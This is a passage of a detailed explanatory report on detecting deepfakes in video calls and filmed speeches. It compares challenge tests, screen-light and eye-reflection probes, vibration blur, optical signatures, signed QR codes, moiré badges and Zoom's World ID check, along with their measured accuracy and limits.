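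Newer detectors also perform worse outside the laboratory. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, report that detectors with 99 per cent accuracy on an established test set fell to 68.2 per cent on real-world deepfakes. Their new collection includes faces with smoothed skin, brightening and enlarged eyes, but also fakes made with newer methods, so beauty filters can't explain the whole drop.

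Audio processing can make deepfakes harder or easier to detect, depending on the type. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that neural-network compression substantially reduced detection performance, even when sound quality remained high. Cleaning up noisy or MP3-compressed recordings with a commercial enhancement tool before the check improved detection.

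These studies used recordings without challenges, and the studies of challenges didn't measure the effect of a meeting service's AI layers. Some conflicts are easy to foresee, though. Noise removal is designed to delete claps and background music, so it might remove the evidence that an honest caller performed the task. Generative compression could cause more trouble, because it works much like one of the programs used to make fakes in GOTCHA, and that program failed most of the challenges. If an honest director covered her mouth on such a call, her own face might break up in the same way.

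Live translation defeats the voice tests more completely, because asking the caller to whisper would test the translation software instead of the caller. The check would have to use the audio from before translation.

### A genuine caller whose words change

Gesture and voice challenges such as GOTCHA and PITCH are designed to detect an impostor at the other end of the call. They do not test whether a genuine caller's words arrive unchanged.

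Suppose the real finance director turns her head, covers her mouth and reads a random sentence aloud. She passes every check because she is a real person responding live. She then tells a clerk, "Pay the Lisbon supplier 40,000 euros, but not before Friday," and a meeting server removes the word "not". The clerk has good evidence that the director is live but hears a false instruction to pay before Friday.

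Repeating the challenge might not reveal the change. A program like IBM's, which searched only for bank details, would leave a test sentence about the weather unchanged. Comparing security codes wouldn't help either if the server has legitimate access to the speech.

A challenge's result also depends on who runs the check. In the Brno design, the caller's browser captures the video and displays the instructions, while a server does all the analysis. An adversary who controls that server, or malicious software on the clerk's device, can report a pass whatever the caller does.

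## Screen-light and vibration tests on video calls

Gesture and voice challenges work only if the caller agrees to do something awkward, but a clerk can also test a face by changing the light that falls on it. Most people on a video call sit in front of a screen that lights their face, and the other party partly controls what that screen shows. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, use this light to check for a false face. The display changes in a controlled way, for example when one party shares a screen that changes colour, and the other party's face should change with it. Software then measures over time how far the face departs from the expected change.

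### Comparing the screen with the face

Shang and Wu, in *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment*, measured the effect in an earlier project. They sat a volunteer in front of a 27-inch monitor that alternated between black and white, and filmed their face with a phone. The brightness of the bridge of the nose rose by roughly a quarter, from about 105 to about 132.

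Suppose the clerk's software makes the shared screen dark or bright in a random order, one second at a time, and measures the brightness of the finance director's nose in the incoming video. The readings in the table are invented but close to Shang and Wu's values.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correlation with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | dark | bright | bright | dark | dark | bright | dark | bright | |
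| Real face | 106 | 131 | 133 | 104 | 107 | 130 | 105 | 132 | 0.996 |
| Fake face with fixed lighting | 118 | 119 | 117 | 118 | 119 | 118 | 117 | 118 | 0 |
| Correctly lit face, one second late | 105 | 106 | 131 | 133 | 104 | 107 | 130 | 105 | −0.23 |

The correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. To calculate it for the real face, the software counts a dark screen as 0 and a bright one as 1, then subtracts each row's average from the values in that row. It multiplies the two differences for each second and adds the products to get 52. It then divides by 52.2, the largest total possible for two series with this much variation, to get 0.996.

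A one-second delay destroys the match. But if the software compares each face reading with the screen one second earlier, the late face also scores 0.996 over the seven remaining seconds. The test has to allow some delay, because the change of light must reach the director and her picture must travel back. It therefore needs a limit on the delay, and a fast enough deepfake will fall within that limit.

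### A trial with ten volunteers

Shang and Wu's system works without a shared screen. The person running the check moves the point where her camera measures light. The camera adjusts its exposure, and her whole picture becomes brighter or darker on the other person's screen. The software reduces each outgoing frame to one brightness value and measures the brightness of the other person's nose in the incoming video ten times a second.

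The software then filters out rapid flicker and looks for large jumps. Four numbers describe the match: the share of screen jumps that also appear on the face, the share of face jumps that also appear on the screen, the correlation between the two curves, and a distance measure that allows for small differences in timing. The software flags a caller whose numbers differ greatly from those of genuine callers, so it needs no deepfakes for training.

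Ten volunteers took part in the main test, using a 27-inch monitor and a phone as the camera. The researchers made the fakes afterwards by feeding recordings to ICface, a face-reenactment program that transfers one person's expressions to another's face. On 15-second clips, the system accepted 92.5 per cent of genuine samples and rejected 94.4 per cent of fakes.

How much repeating the check helps depends on the voting rule. The system declares an attack only if more than 70 per cent of the attempts fail, so with two or three attempts, all of them must fail. That may explain why the system caught slightly fewer fakes with two or three attempts than with one, though the researchers attribute the drop mainly to their random choice of training data. With five attempts, which take 75 seconds, four failures are enough. If errors were independent, the system would then catch about 97 per cent of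 fakes and reject almost no genuine callers.

### A shape reflected in the eye

The cornea, the clear front of the eye, reflects light like a curved mirror. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, display a simple shape on the shared screen and look for its reflection in the caller's eyes. They argue that room light, the setting and make-up can interfere with the subtler change that Gerstner and Farid measure across the face.

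The software finds the eyes in the webcam picture, isolates each iris and converts it to pure black and white. It then slides copies of the shape, in several sizes, across the iris and records the best match. A low score suggests a deepfake.

Guo and colleagues calculate that the eye's reflection of a shape 14.5 centimetres high and 30 centimetres away covers only about 256 pixels (16 by 16) in a 720-line webcam picture. In their formula, the height of the reflection falls almost exactly with the square of the distance, so at 60 centimetres, the middle of the range in the Brno gesture study, the reflection would cover only about 16 pixels (4 by 4).

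The paper's real-world test involved two people on Zoom, about 30 centimetres from the screen. In the genuine videos, the shapes appeared as reflections in their eyes. In fakes made from those videos with Avatarify and DeepFaceLive, the match with the shape was close to zero. The paper gives no error rate, and two people would be too few to support one. Colours showed up poorly in the reflections, possibly because of video compression, but a desk lamp had little effect. The unoptimised software took four seconds to process each frame.

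Guo and colleagues warn that an adversary could predict a fixed shape and add it to the fake. They propose random or more complex patterns, such as the date and time of the meeting. But a date is easy to predict, and a 16-by-16 square has room for only a few legible characters. A random choice among simple shapes would suit the resolution better but would be easier to guess.

### Blur from a vibrating phone

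*Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) presents SFake, a test for smartphones that uses movement instead of light. The calling app runs the phone's vibration motor in a chosen rhythm. Each vibration shakes the camera by about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, which slightly blurs the edges in the picture. A real face blurs in the same rhythm. Face-swap software can copy heavy blur, but Xie and Luo found that it didn't reproduce blur this faint.

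SFake zooms in on the face and selects small areas with strong edges, such as the outline of the mouth. It measures each area's sharpness in every frame, filters out changes that don't fit the rhythm, and passes the resulting 120 numbers for a four-second clip to a small neural network.

The researchers filmed 15 people with eight phone models and cut the recordings into 1,500 clips. They then applied five face-swap tools to the clips, so the fakes were not live. Accuracy ranged from 95.2 to 98.8 per cent, depending on the tool. These figures may be too high, because the network could have trained on some of the same moments and faces it later classified. The researchers cut ten four-second clips from each 20-second recording, so some clips must have overlapped, and they chose the training clips at random.

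The phones also stood in a holder 20 centimetres from the face. When someone held the phone, accuracy fell to 58 per cent in a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Tracking the outline of the face from frame to frame raised accuracy to 92 per cent.

### Gaze and pupil size together

*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes a test that measures two reactions of the eye. A target moves unpredictably across a display while its brightness changes at random. The eyes should follow the target after about 150 milliseconds, and the pupils should react to the light after about 290. An infrared sensor records both reactions, and software checks whether the movements match the target and whether the delays are plausible for a human.

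In the July 2026 study, Kably simulated 10,000 trials for each condition and tested no people. The simulation used published reaction times and assumed values for how much they vary. The table shows how well the test separated genuine responses from deepfakes that added a given delay.

| Delay added by the deepfake | AUC with one round | AUC with ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | 0.502 | 0.492 |
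| 10 milliseconds | 0.541 | 0.643 |
| 25 milliseconds | 0.717 | 0.966 |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| 75 milliseconds | 0.997 | 1.000 |

If the deepfake adds no delay, the test does no better than chance, however many rounds it runs. The gain from ten rounds also depends on the assumption that the deepfake's delay varies independently from round to round. Kably notes that a real system might be consistently fast or slow, in which case averaging would help less.

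The protocol is meant for eye-scanning systems, and its precision would be hard to reproduce on a call. A webcam running at 30 frames a second takes a picture only every 33 milliseconds, and the simulation includes no network. An internet connection whose delay varies by 25 milliseconds could make an honest caller look like a deepfake. Kably also acknowledges that the timing test would accept eye responses relayed to the sensor from a live person, because those responses are human.

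### Screens, rooms and cameras

Screen-light tests work only if the screen provides a noticeable share of the light on the face. In Shang and Wu's trial, acceptance of genuine users fell to about 85 per cent with a 13-inch laptop, and a six-inch phone worked comparably only when it was about 10 centimetres from the face. With the 27-inch monitor in a brightly lit room, acceptance was about 80 per cent. A director who takes the call on a laptop beside a window could therefore fail because the screen is small and the surrounding light is bright.

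Skin tone may also affect accuracy. A given increase in light brightens all skin by the same proportion, but on darker skin this produces a smaller change in pixel values, which noise can hide more easily. Shang and Wu's volunteers had both dark and light skin, but the paper reports accuracy by volunteer, not by skin tone.

The automatic camera exposure that lets the clerk brighten her own picture may also darken the director's picture when the screen brightens, which would cancel part of the signal. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports similar trouble with lighting in a test that follows where people look during two-person calls. The test used extra lamps and a carefully set screen brightness, which the researchers thought would probably be impossible outside a controlled environment.

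Honest callers may also be looking at something else. *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* (Choi, 2024) uses the light from ordinary content, such as lecture slides, to judge whether someone is watching. Its "off-task" category includes both deepfake avatars and real people who are watching something else, so it would include a director reading her email during the clerk's presentation.

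### When meeting software removes the evidence

The AI layers in a meeting can erase each of these cues from a genuine face. A model that relights the director evenly will tend to remove the lighting changes that a screen-light test relies on. Eye correction may remove the reflection in her cornea. Sharpening and skin smoothing alter the fine edges that SFake measures.

Generative compression poses a more basic problem, because the receiving device may draw every later frame with the first picture's lighting. The director's real face would then produce readings like those in the table's "fixed lighting" row. Software that treats a low correlation as proof of a deepfake would reject her because of the compression.

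Ordinary compression can also reduce SFake's accuracy, which dropped sharply when the researchers lowered the video resolution below 1920 by 1080 pixels. They point out that Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other services support that resolution, but these services may still send lower-resolution video over a slow connection. The researchers also suggest running SFake on the phone, before the network degrades the picture, but this requires trusting the phone of the person under suspicion.

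Guo and colleagues used Zoom's default settings, so their few examples survived the processing that one service applied in 2022. The studies by Shang and Wu and by Xie and Luo used recordings made directly on phones. None of the three studies measured how beauty filters, eye correction or AI relighting affect the results for honest callers.

### Faster face swaps and relighting

Shang and Wu expected that adding the right light to a fake would take an attacker too long. They tested genuine light signals with different delays, and the system rejected about 80 per cent of those delayed by 1.3 seconds. They argued that most face-reenactment programs couldn't work that fast.

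That argument no longer holds for face swaps. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several face-swap models on a single high-end consumer graphics card. The table shows some of the results for short videos. A lower lighting error means the swapped face kept more of the original video's lighting.

| Model | Delay | Frames per second | Lighting error |
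|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.050 seconds | 28.6 | 0.252 |
| BlendFace | 0.276 seconds | 16.5 | 0.301 |
| StreamingSwap, the paper's new model | 1.782 seconds | 21.2 | 0.242 |
| DreamID-V | 44.891 seconds | 1.8 | 0.509 |

Video can have a high frame rate and still arrive late. StreamingSwap produces smooth video almost two seconds late because it generates frames in batches, so a strict time limit might still catch it. InSwapper's delay is shorter than any delay Shang and Wu tested. Delays are longer on a real call than in a benchmark, but the face swaps that Firc and colleagues ran live slowed the median response by less than a second.

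The lighting results may matter more than the speed. Reenactment, the technique in Shang and Wu's test, keeps the lighting of the victim's old video. A face swap starts from live video of the impostor, whose face is lit by the screen, and tries to preserve everything except identity, including that lighting. Some of the screen's light may therefore appear on the false face, so the 94.4 per cent rejection rate may not apply to face swaps. The benchmark used recorded videos without a flashing screen, and its lighting scores don't show how much of a sudden change in lighting would survive the swap.

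Software that changes the light in a video has also become much faster. *LiveLight* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for film-making and live streaming that lets the user adjust a virtual lamp's position, strength and colour while the video runs. It processed a 16-frame clip in 1.01 seconds, while the fastest older method in the comparison took 38 seconds. It still loses detail in small or distant faces. Neither this paper nor Luo and colleagues' includes a test of its system against a screen-light check. The success rates from 2020 to 2022 are therefore weak evidence about current deepfakes, but there is no measured failure rate to replace them.

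### Control of the screen, the server and the phone

An adversary on the network might make an honest director fail a timing test by delaying an encrypted call's packets, but the delay wouldn't help a fake face pass.

A server that decodes the meeting is in a stronger position because it handles both the changing screen on its way to the director and the picture of her face on its way back. If whoever controls the server is dishonest, a match between the two is not independent evidence. Running the check on the clerk's own computer doesn't stop the server from altering the picture.

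The tests depend on the tested person's device in different ways. For a screen-light or corneal test, the clerk's software can do the analysis, but the other person's device has to display the pattern and supply a genuine camera picture. Its owner can dim the screen or substitute a virtual camera. If the reflection is missing, the clerk can't tell from that alone whether the screen was dimmed or the face is false.

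SFake requires much more cooperation, because the app has to operate the vibration motor in the suspect's phone, zoom its camera and receive an unaltered picture in return. Shang and Wu raised the same objection to FaceLive, an older system that compared head movements in a video with readings from the phone's motion sensors. They noted that an attacker who owned the phone could falsify the readings or the result. SFake is therefore better suited to a company checking calls between phones it manages than to a clerk checking a stranger's phone.

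## Coded light and visible codes at speeches

When the finance director presents the annual results in a public speech, dozens of people may film her on phones that nobody manages. Most of their clips carry no camera signature, and a video site that re-encodes a signed clip breaks its signature. But the speaker and the organiser control the room, so they can add evidence to the scene that every camera will record.

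An *optical signature* is data about a scene, carried by modulated light in that scene. VeriLight, a 2025 system from Columbia University and MIT, projects an optical signature onto a surface near the speaker. Noise-coded illumination, published the same year by a team based mainly at Cornell University, makes the lamps flicker in a secret pattern. Older proposals display a visible code beside the speaker, and a 2026 method uses a striped badge.

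### How VeriLight describes a face in 150 bits

*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit with a camera, a small projector and a computer. The unit divides the speech into 4.5-second windows. For example, a director might say, "We will not cut the dividend," in window 20.

The unit first measures her face. A face-recognition model produces 512 numbers that describe who she is. Another model takes 16 measurements of her lips and expression in each frame, such as the distance between two points on the lips. At 24 frames a second, that makes 1,728 numbers for the window.

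The projected light can't carry that much data, so the unit has to compress it. An ordinary cryptographic hash wouldn't work, because a camera at a slightly different angle would produce slightly different measurements and a completely different hash. VeriLight uses *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar inputs similar hashes. To make one bit, the software multiplies each of the 1,728 measurements by the matching number in a fixed list of random numbers, then adds the products. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The software does this with 150 different lists to get 150 bits, and makes a separate 150-bit hash of the identity numbers.

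The number of differing bits shows how similar two sets of movements are. If two cameras film the same words and their measurements have a correlation of 0.95, about 15 of the 150 bits will differ on average. For unrelated movements, about 75 will differ.

The unit then adds a window number, the date and its own identifier, and computes an 80-bit message authentication code with a secret key. It spreads each identity hash over two windows to save space.

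During window 21, the projector shows the signature for window 20 as a faint grid of cells on a wall, curtain or podium. It sends a 0 by lighting a cell and then darkening it, and a 1 by doing the reverse. Each of the 87 data cells carries three bits a second for four seconds, which gives 1,044 bits, including error correction. A half-second pause marks the start of each window. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that varies the colour spectrum of LED lamps and fits 128 bits into ten seconds, which is enough for a place and a time but not for a running description of a face.

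VeriLight matches the colour of its light to the surface, and most observers struggled to see it. Schwartz and colleagues told groups of nine people where to look and let them walk to within 1.5 metres of the surface. In all but two settings, the share of people who said the light was on was at most 20 percentage points higher when it was on than when it was off.

### Checking a clip against the light

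To check a clip, software looks for the grid's four corner cells, which flicker six times a second. It uses them to work out the grid's position and angle in the picture, even when the camera was off to one side. The software reads the other cells, corrects errors and checks the authentication code. It then measures the face in window 20, hashes the measurements and compares the result with the hash it read from window 21. If too many bits differ in any window, it reports the video as falsified.

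Identity and movement have separate hashes, so the software can also report which of them changed and when. The project's page, *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025), demonstrates this with a lip-sync fake that begins in the third window.

Checking the authentication code requires the same secret key that created it. A digital signature would avoid this, but a common type has 2,048 bits, about twice what a window can carry. Schwartz and colleagues therefore envision a cloud service that holds the keys and answers queries from viewers and video platforms. An adversary who controlled that service could approve any fake or create valid codes for one.

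The researchers acknowledge that someone could also make the unit describe a false scene by placing it in front of a screen showing a fake video. They suggest adding a depth sensor, which the prototype lacks. Someone who only has access to the clip later can't make a valid signature without the key, but can remove one. VeriLight treats any clip without an intact signature as untrustworthy, so an unaltered close-up that leaves out the wall also fails.

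### What the VeriLight tests measured

Four cameras recorded twenty volunteers as each read six paragraphs aloud with the unit running, producing 257 minutes of genuine video in 474 clips. The paper's introduction mentions more than 1,300 pairs of real and deepfaked videos, while its detailed account of this experiment lists 2,356 fakes made with five programs. Four changed the speaker's expression or lip movements, and the fifth swapped the face.

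VeriLight's AUC was at least 0.99 for every program, while that of the best of ten conventional deepfake detectors ranged from 0.72 to 0.96, depending on the program. VeriLight also caught every fake in its final yes-or-no decisions, but the researchers had set the decision thresholds using data from the same experiment, so that result may be too favourable. They report that almost all the errors were genuine videos labelled fake, but don't give a rate. For one volunteer's session, the software couldn't find the light signal in six genuine clips or in the fakes made from them.

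Those fakes changed the whole speech. A second experiment replaced individual words in recordings of nine people. The table shows how AUC depended on the share of each 4.5-second window that changed.

| Share of the window changed | VeriLight | Best conventional detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20–30% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 30–40% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 40–50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| All of it | 0.98 | 0.90 |

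The director's "not" might last a quarter of a second, or about 6 per cent of a window, which is less than the smallest share in the table. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a replacement even a few frames too long or too short is easier to detect because it shifts everything after it. For replacements of exactly the right length, which are harder to detect, they suggest adding a hash of the transcript. The hash would expose a change from "do" to "do not".

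The researchers also attacked their own system with full knowledge of its models. They trained two deepfake programs to match the original hashes. One never succeeded, and the other passed only by reproducing the speaker's real movements. In a separate test, they altered individual frames to fool the identity check. The altered videos failed the check until the changes caused visible flicker, and then only 4.5 per cent passed. They didn't try the frame-by-frame attack on the movement check, and they don't claim that a successful attack is impossible.

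The recording conditions are the more immediate limit. The system is designed for a camera within 3 metres of the speaker and no more than 60 degrees to the side, without zoom. At 5 metres, some errors remained in the decoded light even after correction. The camera has to stay still, record at least 1080p at 24 frames a second, and keep the whole grid in view. Light in the room must stay below about 4,000 lux, roughly 20 times a typical indoor level. Most people at a results presentation sit more than 3 metres from the stage and hold their phones. Zoom extends the range, but the prototype can't yet handle a moving camera.

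Within those limits, the signal survives ordinary processing well. The software recovered it without errors after the researchers converted the video to another format, cut its bitrate by 90 per cent or applied a phone's photo filters.

### Recovering one lamp from one pixel

Noise-coded illumination covers the whole picture instead of just the face. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination For Forensic And Photometric Video Analysis*, explain it with a single pixel. Its brightness equals the light multiplied by the reflectance, plus noise:

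brightness = (steady light + code) × reflectance + noise

The code is a small random variation in the lamp's light, centred on zero. Reflectance here means how much of that light reaches the camera from a given point in the scene. In the invented example below, the steady light is 200 and the true reflectance is 0.5. The second pixel has the same average brightness as the first, but someone pasted it in later.

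| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Recovered reflectance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp's code | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | |
| Real surface | 101.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 100.9 | 101.2 | 99.3 | 100.6 | 98.7 | 0.49 |
| Pasted object | 100.2 | 99.9 | 100.3 | 99.8 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 0.01 |

To recover the reflectance, the software multiplies each brightness by the code value for that frame and adds up the products. The steady light cancels out because the code values add up to zero. The software then divides the total by the sum of the squared code values, which is 32. For the real surface, the total is 15.6 and the result is 0.49, close to the true 0.5. For the pasted object, the total is 0.4 and the result is 0.01. Someone who doesn't know the code sees only slight noise in both rows.

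Real codes are harder to separate from noise, so most of the Cornell experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a *code image*, which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp lit it. Several lamps can have different codes, and each produces its own code image.

The code also works as a clock. Software compares each part of the video with each part of the code and plots the matches. An unedited recording gives an unbroken diagonal line. A cut makes the line jump, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing.

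### Cuts, inserted objects and compression

Michael and colleagues filmed nine real scenes, including a lecture, a television-style interview and a public event where more than 100 people didn't notice the coded light. They spliced an answer from an earlier sound check into the interview, so the guest appeared to support the use of fake campaign videos. The plot showed that the camera had recorded the answers before the questions.

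The team edited video to add a surveillance camera to a lecture-hall wall and a stuffed animal to a conference table. Both looked plausible in the edited video but appeared dark in the code images because they had never reflected the coded light. They also lacked the shadows that real objects cast.

To test compression, the team edited the timing of four scenes and sent the edited videos through YouTube and Reddit. The analysis revealed the edits each time, including a slowdown to 0.6 times normal speed. Extreme compression affects code images more than the timing analysis, because code images rely on small areas of the picture instead of an average over the whole frame. Continuous movement also blurs them, and areas that reflect little coded light give inconclusive results. In sunlight, the usual timing method failed, and the software had to find shaded areas where the code was stronger.

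The lamp cost less than $50, though the team had to modify its circuit, and an ordinary screen also works in its place. Software can steady handheld video before the analysis, which VeriLight's prototype can't do. But the main results are demonstrations on chosen scenes, with no rates of missed edits or false alarms to compare with VeriLight's.

### Can a forger copy the flicker?

Schwartz and colleagues object that the flicker in the Cornell method doesn't depend on what the speaker says or does, so a forger could copy a valid pattern from a genuine video onto a fake. They also object that the method needs an expert to interpret the images, whereas VeriLight gives an answer automatically.

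The Cornell paper, which appeared at about the same time, isn't a direct reply but contains an argument against the first objection. The flicker in each pixel depends on how much of the lamp's light that point reflects, so the pattern carries an image of the original scene. If a forger copies it onto a different scene, the code image won't match the visible picture. A convincing fake therefore needs a second image that shows the false scene lit only by the coded lamp, with matching shapes and shadows. Michael and colleagues argue that this makes forgery harder even for someone who has learned the secret code. In their tests of several informed attacks, the fakes tended to show traces of the original video or inconsistencies with the rest of the scene.

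This is a good answer to simple copying, but it shows only that forgery becomes harder, not by how much. The Cornell team concedes that its method has particular trouble with edits that change a surface's colour or brightness but not its shape. The copying objection is also untested, since Schwartz and colleagues report no experiment in which they copied the flicker.

For the director's sentence, the length of video analyzed at once matters more. A code image that combines 15 seconds of video is poorly suited to showing a quarter-second change in the lips. VeriLight's hash tracks the lips directly, although it is also weak at detecting very short edits. If someone changes the profit figure on the slide behind her, only the Cornell method can reveal it.

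The two teams' disagreement about the need for an expert is mostly over whether it is a fault. The Cornell team describes an optional automatic measure for timing edits but wants a person to judge the evidence in context. This approach suits an investigation of a disputed clip but is much less useful to a platform that has to check thousands of clips an hour. The team also leaves open who should have access to the codes.

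### QR codes beside the speaker

A visible code can carry much more data than hidden light. In *WordSig*, Critch (2022) proposed having a speaker's phone turn speech into a stream of QR codes. Each code contains the words from a two-second segment and a digital signature for the previous segment. Anyone with the speaker's public key can check the stream, so no service has to keep a shared secret. The paper describes the design but reports no tests.

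WordSig signs only the words. Critch gives the example of a police chief who points at a man and says, "This man is not a fugitive." An editor could replace the man with someone else, and the signature would still be valid.

TalkLock, from the University of Maryland, signs features of the sound instead. Shahid and Roy (2023), in *Is this my president speaking?*, argue that a transcript misses tone and speed, and that speech recognition may produce different words at the stage and in the audience. For each second of speech, their system records 150 values that describe how the sound's energy changes over time and frequency. Each QR code carries the values for the last two seconds, a sequence number and a digital signature. A neural network then checks whether the sound in a clip matches the signed values.

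The accuracy reported in the abstract is 94.4 per cent, but the average was 87.6 per cent across all test conditions and 85 per cent with four people speaking live. If errors in the live test were equally common in real and fake seconds, a genuine one-minute speech would trigger about nine false alarms. Noise near the recording phone, such as applause, can also make authentic speech look altered.

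The two teams differ on how large the code must be. Shahid and Roy say a camera read their code, which was at most three inches wide, from more than 20 feet (about 6 metres). Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier work that found a code must exceed 20 by 20 centimetres for all devices to read it within 3 metres and 45 degrees. The difference may come from the cameras and angles. In either case the code has to stay in the picture, and many speakers may not accept a flickering square beside their face.

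### A badge that needs no power

*Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a badge made of a ridged plastic sheet over printed stripes. The ridges and stripes have slightly different spacing, so together they create wide bands called moiré fringes. When the camera or the badge moves sideways, the fringes shift in proportion to the badge's movement in the picture. Software measures both movements and calculates their correlation, which should be close to 1 in a real recording.

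The average was 0.87 in 87 real videos and 0.57 in 92 AI-generated ones. The generated videos were difficult examples because each started from a real frame and the researchers had discarded 229 others with obvious faults. The two groups' scores still overlap. If the scores followed bell curves with the published spreads, the AUC would be about 0.88. The generators were Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and LTX-2, so the result may not hold for later models.

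The badge can help show that a camera filmed a real scene, but it doesn't protect the rest of the picture. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that a face swap will pass the check if it leaves the badge untouched. The method also can't work if both the badge and the camera stay still.

### How soon a live viewer would know

An investor watching the presentation live needs an answer within seconds. None of these projects tested a complete live service, but their designs and published timings allow an estimate of the delay.

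| System | Delay before the evidence is complete | Computing time per second of video |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLight | 4.5 to 9 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Noise-coded illumination | about 15 seconds at 30 frames a second | no figure, and an analyst reads the result |
| TalkLock | about 0.2 to 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| WordSig | 2 to 4 seconds | untested |
| Moiré badge | half a second at 60 frames a second | no figure |

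VeriLight's delay varies because each word has to wait for its own window to end and then for the whole next window. Computing time is the larger obstacle. The prototype took an average of 86 seconds to check a 30-second clip on a laptop, so it would be almost 19 minutes behind at the end of a ten-minute speech. Schwartz and colleagues expect graphics processors and parallel processing to reduce this delay considerably. TalkLock is faster but would still fall about 13 seconds behind for every minute of speech.

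### Replaced sound and translated speech

The next table shows how each system should respond to five changes to a recording of the director. The entries follow from the systems' designs, and the researchers tested only some of these responses.

| Change | VeriLight | Noise-coded illumination | TalkLock | WordSig | Moiré badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words in the sound, same picture | misses it | misses it | detects it | detects it | misses it |
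| Another person's face | detects it | can reveal it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| A different slide behind her | misses it | reveals it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Several seconds cut out | detects it | reveals it | detects it | detects it | untested |
| An honest dub, same picture | passes it without checking the words | passes it without checking the words | flags it as false | finds that the words don't match | passes it without checking the words |

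The most serious gap in the two light-based systems is that they don't detect replaced sound. If someone changes "We will not cut the dividend" in the soundtrack but not the picture, the light still matches the face. A viewer might notice that the speaker's lips don't fit the words, but few participants in the 2014 study of spoken security codes did.

AI processing could also remove the evidence from a genuine recording. Noise-coded illumination is made to resemble camera noise, which video clean-up software is designed to remove, and generative compression might redraw the wall that carries VeriLight's grid. The published tests of compression and simple filters don't show how well either system would work on such a channel.

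Translation can make VeriLight wrongly accept or wrongly reject a clip. If the director speaks German and a service dubs her into English without changing the picture, VeriLight will pass the clip whether or not the translation keeps the "nicht" ("not"). If the service also reshapes her lips to fit the English, VeriLight should report a perfect translation as falsified. TalkLock would reject any dub, because the sound no longer matches the original. WordSig would at least preserve her signed German words in the picture, where a viewer who knows both languages could compare them with the English.

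## Matching a meeting participant to a verified identity

Gesture and screen-light tests can help detect a fake face, but they don't establish whose face it is. To identify the person, a company needs an earlier picture to compare with the face on the call. Zoom's business customers can now do this with World ID, a credential from World, the identity project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, develops the technology.

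The two companies announced the integration in April 2026. It became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October, according to Torpey (2026) in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. The integration grew out of Deep Face, a tool World was already piloting in 2025 to confirm that the other person on a call is human, according to Biometric Update's *World's latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny Orb*.

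### Three pictures of one face

A participant first enrols at an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the face and irises. The Orb converts the iris image into a numerical code, which World uses to establish that each person is unique. Tools for Humanity says the Orb then deletes everything, leaving an encrypted copy on the user's device.

That copy contains the images, their metadata and the data derived from them. *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024), published under World's former name, Worldcoin, explains that the project used to delete this information by default and that keeping it on the phone allows face authentication. The meeting check therefore depends on a stored picture that the original World ID did not need.

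During a meeting, the World app on the participant's phone compares three pictures:

- the image from the Orb, which carries a digital signature
- a selfie that the participant takes at that moment, with a check for liveness
- a frame of the participant's video, which Zoom supplies through its Realtime Media Streams service

The Orb image records who enrolled, the selfie shows this person is at the phone now, and the frame links them to the meeting. Zoom (2026) says the comparison happens on the device and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive personal data. The customer's organisation learns only that the participant is human and matches the enrolled person.

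The signature lets the app detect a substituted enrolment picture. World mentions no signature on the selfie or the meeting video, so the result doesn't protect the video the way C2PA's signatures protect each segment of a broadcast.

### How long one check lasts

Zoom describes a quick check when someone joins. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* adds that a host can turn on a waiting room that admits only people who have passed, and that participants can ask one another for a new check during the call. Anyone who passes gets a "Verified Human" badge on their video tile, visible to everyone in the meeting.

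According to Torpey, one successful check keeps the badge active on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. If the finance director passes at nine on Monday morning, the clerk may still see her badge in a different meeting just before nine on Tuesday. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, and the check compares only one or a few of them. A clerk about to make a payment should therefore ask for a new check rather than rely on the badge.

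The badge also doesn't identify the person. World says its credential lets people prove they are real and unique without revealing their identity. In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, calls it closer to a CAPTCHA replacement than a traditional identity system. World also says that a match confirms the person is the human "who is expected", but that holds only if someone, normally the employer, has reliably linked the Zoom account to the director. When a stranger calls from outside the company, the badge shows only that an enrolled person passed a check on that account.

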